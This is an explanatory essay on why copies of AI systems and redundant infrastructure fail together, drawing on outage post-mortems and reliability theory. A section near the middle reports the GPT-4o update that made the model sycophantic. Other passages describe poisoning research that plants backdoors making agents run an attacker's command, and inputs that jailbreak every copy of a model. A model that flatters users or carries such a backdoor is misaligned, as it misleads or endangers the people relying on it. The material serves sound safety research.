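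Redundant systems at nuclear plants have so far shared faults more often than they have failed together. The NRC review describes an EPRI study of 322 events in digital systems at American nuclear plants between 1987 and 2006. Of the 49 events in safety systems, 27 involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel, but none of them disabled an entire safety system. EPRI linked only one potential system-wide failure to software. A flaw in an automatic self-test could, under certain conditions, have blocked the signal to inject emergency cooling water, and operators would have had to start the injection by hand.

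That is encouraging, and EPRI attributes it partly to simple designs and strict rules on independence. But safety systems rarely have to act, so a shared defect has few chances to cause a failure. A hospital's X-ray model runs all day, so any defect in it has far more chances to be triggered.

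## Shared operating software and updates that reach every site

Besides the X-ray model, the hospitals' servers share an operating system, security software and libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. An automatic update can add a defect to any of these at every site within minutes, so even if ten hospitals used ten different models, all ten models could stop working on the same morning.

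### The argument against software monoculture

Security specialists were debating this problem when Windows ran on almost every personal computer. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society:

1. Advanced societies depend on networked computers for electricity, food distribution, air traffic control and much else.
2. Nearly all the computers that ordinary people use run Windows. One estimate put its share above 97%.
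3. Computers with the same operating system have the same security holes. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can get into the next computer without guessing anything about it.
4. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach the spares too.
5. Patches cannot keep up. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, and in very complex software a repair often introduces a new flaw.
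6. The remaining defence is to use several kinds of computer, as farmers plant several crops.

Geer and six other specialists concluded that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The trade association that published their report had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, but it said that it and the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

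The paper's point about spare computers applies directly to AI systems. Its estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems is much less reliable, because it is based on the volume of code and a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of that volume, not on a count of flaws. The 50% cap is also crude. One attack could still stop half the computers in an industry, and a hospital that ran only Windows could lose all its computers even if the industry as a whole complied.

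### What diversity costs

Airlines standardise their aircraft because it makes buying, flying and maintaining the fleet cheaper, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of the same type. Aucsmith makes this comparison in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a pair of short essays for and against diversity. Organisations standardise their computers for the same reason, and those that write their own programs would have to rewrite them for each extra system.

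Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six other specialists, later found three flaws in its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) notes that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached, or at most about 1%. This is a good objection where many different people manage the computers, but it is weaker for a fleet of AI servers under one operator, whose control plane gives every server the same patches and settings.

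He also thinks the argument understates the skill needed to run two systems. A single system that experts have locked down can be much safer than two systems run by less expert staff, and a small hospital IT department may not have even one person who knows either system well.

Schneier also objects that two operating systems are little better than one. Traditional potato farming in South America was resilient because farmers grew hundreds of varieties, but no IT department has hundreds of operating systems to choose from. A second system also gives attackers a second set of vulnerabilities to try.

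Whether that makes a mixed network worse depends on what the owner needs to prevent. Suppose each of two operating systems has a fault that stops all its machines on one day in 1,000, and the two fail independently. A network that uses only one system stops completely once in 1,000 days. A network split equally between them loses half its machines about once in 500 days, but loses all of them only once in a million days. Two systems are therefore far better than one if the owner needs to keep some X-ray servers running, and some blockchain networks run several client programs for the same reason. Schneier is right if the owner needs to keep patient records secret, because a thief may need to break into only one machine.

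He still considers monoculture dangerous. He just thinks that protecting the infrastructure people already have deserves more of their time and money.

### How one change reaches every site

Geer and colleagues worried mainly about worms, which have to break into each computer. A supplier's update does not have to break in, because every machine already accepts it. A bad one typically spreads like this:

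1. An engineer or an automatic process makes a change. It may be new program code, but often it is a setting or a data file that running programs read.
2. Automatic checks examine the change and catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for.
3. The control plane copies the change to every site, or the machines fetch it at regular intervals.
4. Each machine loads it. They all run the same program, so a file that crashes one will probably crash the rest.
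5. The machines restart, load the same file and crash again until somebody supplies a good one, often through the same control plane.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has data centres in hundreds of cities. Cloudflare (2026) says that a change to its configuration, the settings and data that control how its software behaves, reaches 90% of its servers within seconds. It built the system this way so that it could respond quickly to attacks and customers could change their own settings immediately.

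### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between a website and its visitors. They use a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, or automated program. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make the prediction. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network because bots change their tactics quickly.

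Cloudflare (2025) gives the sequence of events, in UTC:

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on the database so that users could see details of some underlying tables.
2. The query that builds the feature file looked up a table by name without specifying which database it meant. It now found the same table in two places and returned duplicate entries.
3. The file, which normally listed about 60 features, now listed more than 200.
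4. The software on the servers had set aside memory for at most 200 features. When the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that all the traffic passes through, met a longer file, it had no instructions for handling the error and crashed.
5. By 11:28, visitors to customers' websites were getting error pages.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although the number of features must have more than tripled to pass the limit. The limit was a reasonable precaution against running out of memory, and it was set well above normal use. The problem was that the proxy stopped handling traffic when it could have kept using the previous file.

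Cloudflare's engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, part by part, which is normally good practice. But whichever part ran the query, the resulting file went to the entire network. The file was bad whenever an updated part had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, describes how the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Making the change gradually did not limit the damage, and it made the cause harder to find. The engineers at first suspected an attack, especially as Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

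At 14:24 Cloudflare stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 a good file had restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06. It was the company's worst outage since 2019.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the same bad file made the two fail differently. Customers on the new proxy got error pages. The old proxy kept serving traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many human visitors, but other websites on the old proxy were unaffected. Monitoring software that only counts error messages would have missed the old proxy's failure.

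Engineers also used the old software in the repair. At 13:05, they switched two internal services back to an earlier version of the proxy, which reduced the errors more than an hour before anyone fixed the file.

Some customers got around the failure by temporarily leaving Cloudflare and directing visitors to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first do so at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and stayed available, but its connections became slower. The delay that ThousandEyes measured rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds in Tokyo and from 4.1 to 8.3 milliseconds in Seattle. Customers that switched also lost Cloudflare's protection against bots. Their separately run servers kept them online, which no number of extra Cloudflare sites could have done.

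### Other updates that failed everywhere

The security company CrowdStrike released the most damaging update of this kind on 19 July 2024. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes.

The fault had been on customers' machines since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. Every earlier rule of this type, including those used in testing, accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there, and the program tried to read memory past the end of its list. The whole computer crashed because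 the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Many of CrowdStrike's customers had a defence against bad updates, but it did not cover this one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind the latest release of the program. Those settings did not apply to the rules, which came through a separate, faster channel. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so an organisation with mixed systems still had some working machines, much as Geer and colleagues would have predicted.

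Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with a dormant fault. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers had added a feature two weeks earlier to the software that checks whether requests are within a customer's limits. They released it region by region, and nothing went wrong because no policy yet used the new code. Then someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the checking software crashed in all of them. Engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because many programs restarted at once and overloaded a database.

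On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software disabled control planes at OpenAI. According to *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers had installed the software on all of OpenAI's server clusters within 29 minutes. It made every server send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, and in the largest clusters these requests overwhelmed the control plane. The servers that answered users should have kept running without it, but they depended on it for the directory they used to find each other.

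A test on a smaller cluster had revealed no problem because the load grew with the size of the cluster. Stored copies of the directory kept services working for up to 20 minutes, which allowed the installation to continue. Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., when users first noticed trouble, but they could not remove the software because doing so required the control plane. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38 p.m.

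After that outage, OpenAI promised to release every change to its infrastructure configuration in monitored stages. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026, a configuration change incompatible with an internal service caused errors in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the platform that other companies use to reach OpenAI's models. Engineers reversed the change after about 50 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system let an automatic process install it again, and the errors returned for another half hour. OpenAI's planned improvements again included detecting problems before a change reaches all users.

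Different models can also fail together in this way. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change apparently caused two hours of errors across several of Google's Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026). A customer who kept a second Gemini model as a backup could have lost both if they reached them through the same global service.

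Most of what is publicly known about these outages comes from the companies responsible. Their accounts of what happened are probably reliable because they have the logs, but their promises about prevention deserve more caution, as OpenAI's record shows.

### Libraries that many organisations share

Ten independent hospitals have no common control plane, but a shared library can still expose them to the same failure. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to models from many developers in one format. Libraries like this make it easier to keep a second developer's model in reserve. But if a hospital reaches both models through the same library, a compromise of that library can affect its access to both, even if the models are otherwise unrelated.

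A hospital that automatically fetches the latest version of every library may receive a malicious release within hours. One that keeps a fixed version until its staff have tested the next will avoid the release if somebody discovers and withdraws it before the hospital installs it.

### Updating sites at different times

The strongest argument that distribution protects against software faults is that operators need not update every site at once. In a staged rollout, an operator installs an update at a few sites and continues only if they stay healthy. Cloudflare was already releasing new program code this way before its 2025 outages. The new code handled traffic from Cloudflare's own employees first, then from customers on the free plan, then from a growing share of everyone else, and the system automatically reversed a release if it detected a problem.

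Suppose a network of 1,000 hospitals starts installing an update that crashes a server within an hour. The damage depends on how many hospitals have installed the update by the time the first server crashes.

| Hospitals with the update | Servers that crash | Extra load on each remaining server |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 11% |
| 100% | 1,000 | No servers remain |

When 1% or 10% of sites have been updated, the other hospitals can take over the X-rays if they have a little spare capacity, because their servers still run the old version.

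Staging updates can do more to prevent total failure than adding sites. In the earlier example, three sites all went down together about once in 27 years, and adding seven more hardly helped. If the shared cause is always a bad update, and staging catches nine in ten bad updates at the first site, all three sites would go down together about once in 249 years.

Even an operator with 1,000 servers in one building could stage an update by installing it on ten of them first. Separate sites help more when each has its own control plane, because a bad change to one control plane then leaves the others working.

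OpenAI's outage of 12 February 2026 shows that staging a rollout can limit a failure, but also that an operator can easily make a stage too large. OpenAI (2026) says that a routine deployment accidentally removed a file that some of its clusters needed to direct requests. The other clusters kept working, and engineers paused the rollout before it reached them. But the affected clusters were handling most of ChatGPT's traffic, so the share of successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point. Service returned to normal within 20 minutes.

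### When staging does not help

A staged rollout catches only the faults that show up before the next stage begins. If an update goes to 1% of the 1,000 hospitals at first, 10% after an hour and 100% an hour later, a fault that takes 90 minutes to appear will hit 100 hospitals, and one that takes three hours will hit all of them. OpenAI's stored directories caused this problem in 2024 by delaying visible failures until the rollout was nearly complete.

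Rare triggers cause a similar problem. Suppose each hospital reads ten X-rays an hour and one image in 1,000 crashes the updated software. In the first hour, the ten updated hospitals read 100 images, which gives only a 10% chance of a crash. The next stage covers 1,000 images and is more likely than not to reveal the fault, but the update still has about a one in three chance of reaching every hospital without a crash. Keeping the update at the first ten hospitals for a whole day would raise the chance of catching the fault there to 91%.

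More time would not have been enough for Google, because its faulty code had already been in production for two weeks without anyone using it. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing new code with unusual or damaged input, and by switching on each new feature in stages after installing it. Google concluded that switching its feature on in stages would have caught the fault before the outage. Tests away from real users can still miss faults. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that a configuration change that disrupted ChatGPT on 3 February 2026 had passed internal tests.

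Urgent security patches pose a harder choice, because every site that waits for a patch remains open to attack. Geer and colleagues note that the Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a hole that Microsoft had issued a patch for six months earlier. Suppose attackers break into 1% of unpatched hospitals every hour, and one urgent patch in 100 has a fault that stops every server. If the patch were held back for a day, attackers would break into about 21% of the hospitals. Installing it everywhere at once would shut down 1% of them on average, but only because there is a 1% chance of shutting down all of them. Immediate installation therefore loses fewer sites on average, but an operator whose main concern is total failure has a reason to wait.

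Cloudflare faced this choice on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its worst outage in years. To protect customers quickly from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, its engineers made a configuration change that went to the whole network at once. The change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare for about 25 minutes.

Staging an update need not add much delay when a fault appears immediately. CrowdStrike's bad rule crashed a computer the next time the operating system sent a certain kind of notification, so a trial on 1% of machines would probably have exposed it within minutes. A delay that short would rarely matter, even for a security update. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all staged their rollouts of program code, but in each case the change that triggered the failure went through a faster channel for rules, policies or settings. CrowdStrike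 has since introduced stages for its detection rules. Cloudflare now sends out most of its internal configuration changes gradually, because it decided that it rarely needs to make them everywhere at once.

Even a fault that engineers notice early can spread if they cannot stop or reverse the change, as happened to OpenAI in 2024 and again in July 2026. Cloudflare found that its security tools had slowed its engineers during both of its outages, because those tools depended on the network that had failed. It has since created backup routes into 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026.

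Cloudflare's servers now also keep their previous configuration if they cannot read a new one. This safeguard would have prevented the crashes of 18 November, when the new file was too long to load. It would not protect the hospitals from an update to the X-ray model that loads normally but changes which collapsed lungs the model misses.

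## Copies of one model at many sites

The harm from a flawed model that reads X-rays depends partly on how often its copies fail on the same images. The copies tend to make the same mistakes because their weights are identical, though differences between the sites may make their mistakes vary a little.

### What copies share and what can differ

Copies of a model share everything it learned and are susceptible to the same unusual or deceptive inputs. If somebody tampered with the training data, every copy also has any hidden behaviour that resulted.

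Almost everything around the weights can vary between copies. A chatbot usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two copies may answer the same question differently. Their contexts (the instructions, documents and earlier conversation supplied with a request) may also differ. One hospital may connect its copy to a tool that retrieves a patient's old scans. Another may train its copy further on local images, which changes the weights slightly, so the model is no longer strictly a copy.

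Copies of one model can answer the same prompt differently even with random choice switched off. Chips round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and different chips use different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which word is chosen when two candidates are almost equally likely. Once one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too. Other people's requests can also change an answer, because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

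*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and on practically every problem the answers of models that reason at length diverged early. Differences in context can have as large an effect as differences in chips. One model they tested receives the current date in its standing instructions, and when the tests ran over two days, the change of date alone made up to 37.6% of answers diverge.

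Such differences can make copies look more independent than they are, because two differently worded answers may contain the same mistake. They matter even less for the X-ray model, which scores each image and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Rounding could change the outcome only for an image whose score is very close to the threshold.

### Why copies fail on the same inputs

The shared-cause formula used a fixed chance of failure for each site, but a model's chance of failure depends on the input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written at NASA, works out the consequences for programs that separate programmers write to the same specification. The mathematics also applies to copies.

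Let q(x) be the probability that a copy fails when it receives input x. Suppose that, for any given input, one copy's failure does not change another's chance of failing. If n copies all receive x, they all fail with probability q(x)ⁿ. The overall rate is the average over all inputs, counting each input as often as it occurs:

all-fail rate = average of q(x)ⁿ

If the copies failed independently, the probability that all n fail would be the nth power of the average of q(x). The true probability is never lower than this and is usually higher. For two copies, the difference is the average of q² minus the square of the average of q, which is the variance of q. Two copies therefore fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make them fail. The same holds for more copies, because the curve yⁿ bends upwards.

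Copies can fail together even when they don't affect each other. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is because both coins are always under the same condition, just as a difficult image is difficult for every copy.

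The gap is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose 1% of images are very hard, and each copy of the X-ray model fails on one of these with probability 0.9 and on any other image with probability 0.001.

1. The average failure rate of one copy is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%.
2. Three copies all fail at a rate of 0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.001³, or about 0.73%.
3. Three independent systems with the same average would all fail on one image in a million.

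| Copies | All fail on about one image in | The same if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 123 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 137 | 1 million |
| 10 | 287 | 100 quintillion |

These figures apply when every copy receives the same image, as when one copy gives a second opinion on another's reading. Copies at ten hospitals doing routine work may receive different images.

A majority vote helps even less. The majority of three copies would be wrong on 0.97% of images, barely better than one copy. A vote among nine or more copies is very slightly worse than a single copy, because each extra copy makes a wrong majority more likely on the hard images. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this can happen whenever some inputs have a failure probability above one half.

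The shared-cause formula is a special case of theirs, in which q is 1 on a fraction c of occasions and s on the rest. In the extreme case of a model with no randomness, q is always 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power leaves it unchanged, so all the copies fail together exactly as often as a single copy fails.

The numbers in the X-ray example are invented, and Eckhardt and Lee also had to invent theirs, because nobody had measured how q varies. In their main example, five separately written programs with a majority vote were about a hundred times more reliable than one. If the programs had failed independently, they would have been more than a hundred thousand times more reliable. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 programs, not five, to get the failure rate below one in a billion.

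### How alike the copies' errors are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) later measured this for language models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They put 529 Fermi questions to 15 openly available models, in teams of 2 to 30 copies. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference.

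The results supported both parts of the argument. On any one question, the copies' deviations from their own average were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). Across questions, two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.906 for the median model, because the copies all made large errors on the same questions. By the effective-number formula, 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Averaging 30 independent answers with no shared bias on any question would have reduced it by at least 74%.

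When teams of five copies saw each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error was essentially unchanged. In four models, a higher randomness setting made the answers more than four times as spread out but changed the team's error by at most about 1%. All 15 models were fairly small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič had switched off extended reasoning, so leading models might gain more from repeated attempts.

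Some evidence suggests that copies of larger models are less useful as checks on each other. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each question once without randomness and 15 times with it. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so a larger share of their errors were ones that every copy would probably make. Software that detects errors by comparing repeated answers did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

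### Poisoned training data

Developers train large language models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning means planting documents there so that a model learns something the attacker wants. Attackers often want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The probability q is close to zero on ordinary inputs but may be high on inputs with the trigger. A hospital cannot remove the backdoor by reinstalling the model, because every copy has it.

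Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

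One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is a fairly mild fault. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

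Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of three models with a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary work, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. A trigger that an attacker would have to plant was much less effective, at 10.5% for the largest agent.

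Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability. Ten hospitals could therefore test such a model thoroughly and get identical results, yet all miss the poisoning if none of their tests included the trigger.

The 92.7% is better evidence that some copy will misbehave than that all of them will. An agent with an 8% chance of obeying on each attempt would obey at least once in 32 attempts 93% of the time, but three copies would all obey on the same occasion only about once in 2,000. The attacker in this experiment also controlled a share of the training text about 600 times as large as the share that 250 documents made up for Souly and colleagues' largest models. When Hu and colleagues made the attacker's share 200 times smaller, the backdoor still worked occasionally in the 4-billion-parameter agent.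 Larger models were more vulnerable throughout, but all three were tiny compared with leading models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault in the weights can also change a model's general behaviour, without any special trigger. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

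OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, much like the first stage of a staged rollout. The fault was probably active from the start, but the users seemed to like the new version, so the trial counted in its favour. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. A staged rollout catches a change in behaviour only if somebody is measuring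 that behaviour and regards the change as bad.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault reached all its users in two days, but the company could also remove it nearly as fast. If ten independent hospitals had each run a downloaded copy of a model, its developer could only have asked them to replace a faulty version. Some might have kept an older version and avoided the fault, while others might have run the faulty one for months.

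### Inputs that deceive every copy

An attacker who has one copy of a model can search in private for an input that makes it misread an image or comply with a request it should refuse, then expect that input to work on the other copies. Random variation between copies gives little protection, because the attacker can usually try again. An input that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts.

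Further training changes a model more than randomness does. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that deceptive images made for the original model often failed after the whole model was retrained for another use. But some weaknesses persisted, and an attacker who knew only the original could still exploit them. *One Leak Away* (2025) likewise found that language models inherit such weaknesses from the model they were developed from. Ten hospitals that each adapt the same public model would therefore share some security flaws.

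### The same weights on three kinds of chip

Claude's problems in August and September 2025 are a counter-example, because the same models ran on several kinds of chip and some of the faults occurred on only one. According to Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), two of the three faults occurred only on Google's chips, and neither affected customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The third, a routing error, affected up to 16% of requests to one model overall, but no more than 0.18% of those through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% of those through Google's.

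The compiler bug shows how a fault can depend on the chip. The model calculated the probability of each possible next word in 16-bit numbers, but Google's chips work natively in 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. The compiler converted only some steps to 32-bit, so two parts of the program could identify different words as the most probable. Sometimes the program excluded the most probable word altogether. Copies with the same weights on Nvidia's or Amazon's chips did not use that compiler.

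This containment also made the faults harder to diagnose. The first fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic did not announce that engineers had found the causes of all the reported problems until 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident. Because the symptoms differed between platforms, users' complaints contradicted each other and looked like a random decline. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because whether it appeared could depend on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

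The variety of chips caused only part of the delay. Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Those problems would have slowed the engineers on a single platform too. If every server had used Google's chips, the two chip faults could have reached far more users, but the complaints would probably have been easier to interpret.

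### Whether local changes make copies independent

Differences in instructions and software might limit the spread of faults in those layers, just as differences in chips can limit the spread of a compiler fault. This happened in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes to settings, memory handling and instructions. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who sent requests to the same models through their own software. As in 2025, the changes reached different users at different times, which made the causes hard to find.

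Shared instructions can also give models with different weights the same fault. One of the three changes was an instruction to keep answers short. When Anthropic later tested the effect of each instruction, this one lowered the scores of two versions of Claude by 3% on one evaluation.

Giving copies different instructions does less to reduce mistakes that come from their shared weights. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) gave a model many personas, such as different kinds of expert, and had them vote on which stories were alike. The average persona was right 59% to 76% of the time, and the vote was 1.4 to 5 percentage points more accurate. By contrast, a majority vote of 11 independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would be right 97% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similarly small benefit when they gave each of five models its own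 method for breaking a question into parts. The error fell by 4.6%, which could have been chance given how many variations they tried.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a more favourable result. They asked five language models, in two formats, to judge which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, a model's errors in the two formats were slightly less alike than the errors of different models. On another set, they were clearly more alike. Changing the format can therefore make the errors of copies differ as much as those of different models, but not reliably. The models were right only about 63% of the time on the first set, where guessing would give 50%. Weak judges probably make many mistakes that depend on how the question is presented, so the effect may be smaller for a model that is usually right.

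Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from the same original model, changing only the random numbers used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the group raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. The two judges' errors were far less alike than the near-identical errors of true copies, but they were not close to independent.

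Additional training can also leave old mistakes almost unchanged. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. For one of Meta's language models and a related model that can also read images, the figure was 97%, so learning to read images had apparently done little to change the model's mistakes.

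Local training is most likely to remove a shared fault when the local data include the inputs that trigger it. If one of the ten hospitals has the third make of X-ray machine, it can train its copy on images from that machine and may remove the blind spot there. The other nine have no such images, so even if each trains its copy on thousands of its own X-rays, all nine copies will probably still miss the same collapsed lungs when those hospitals start using that machine.

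## What turns a shared fault into a simultaneous failure

A fault that every copy shares causes a mass failure only if its trigger reaches many copies before anyone can respond. Suppose that each year, one of the ten hospitals buys the make of X-ray machine that exposes their model's blind spot. Radiologists at the first hospital would have a year to notice the model's mistakes, and the developer could retrain it before the second hospital's machine arrived. If all ten bought the machine in the same week, the model could start making those mistakes at every hospital before anyone had time to fix it.

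### Response time

The response time runs from the first failure until the systems that still work are safe. In that time somebody has to notice the failure, find the cause, fix it or switch something off, and get the change to every site.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals share a fault and the trigger reaches them one after another, at even intervals. Each hospital fails when the trigger arrives unless its fault has already been repaired.

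| Time the trigger takes to reach all 1,000 | Failures if the repair takes an hour | Failures if the repair takes a day |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1 | 3 |
| A week | 6 | 143 |
| A day | 42 | 1,000 |
| A minute | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A quick repair protects most of the hospitals if the trigger takes a day or a week to reach them all. If it takes a minute, only safeguards that are already running can help. In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly for a team of people, but too late for millions of computers.

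A slow trigger can also affect every site if nobody notices the early failures. For example, a missed collapsed lung may not be discovered until somebody audits the readings six months later. A trigger that takes three months to reach every hospital would then affect them all before anyone found the fault.

### Kinds of trigger

Distance between sites is useful against some triggers and nearly useless against others.

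| Trigger | Example | What geographic distribution does |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One hospital buys a new make of X-ray machine | Limits the failure to that site |
| Regional | A blackout changes conditions across a city | Protects sites outside the region |
| Broadcast | A control plane sends a bad setting to every server | Nothing, unless the operator sends changes to one region at a time |
| Timed | A software licence expires | Little, because clocks agree everywhere |
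| Self-spreading | A worm copies itself between computers | Little, because networks cross any distance in a fraction of a second |

Distance can help against a timed trigger if the deadline depends on local time. A licence that expires at midnight local time would stop a server in Auckland about half a day before one in London, and engineers might renew the London licence in the meantime. If the licence expires at midnight universal time, both servers would stop at once.

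Some timed triggers depend on a machine's own history. If a bug crashes a server after 200 days of running without a restart, ten servers that started on the same day will crash on the same day. Restarting them in different weeks would separate the crashes, even if all ten were in the same room.

### The San Francisco blackout

Each car in a robotaxi fleet is a physically separate AI system with its own sensors, computer and battery. On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 800 to 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Gioino (2026), *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

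Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or roughly seven to nine per car in the fleet. Their driving software could therefore usually handle a dark signal. But the requests for confirmation came close together and created a backlog, and some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for an answer. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

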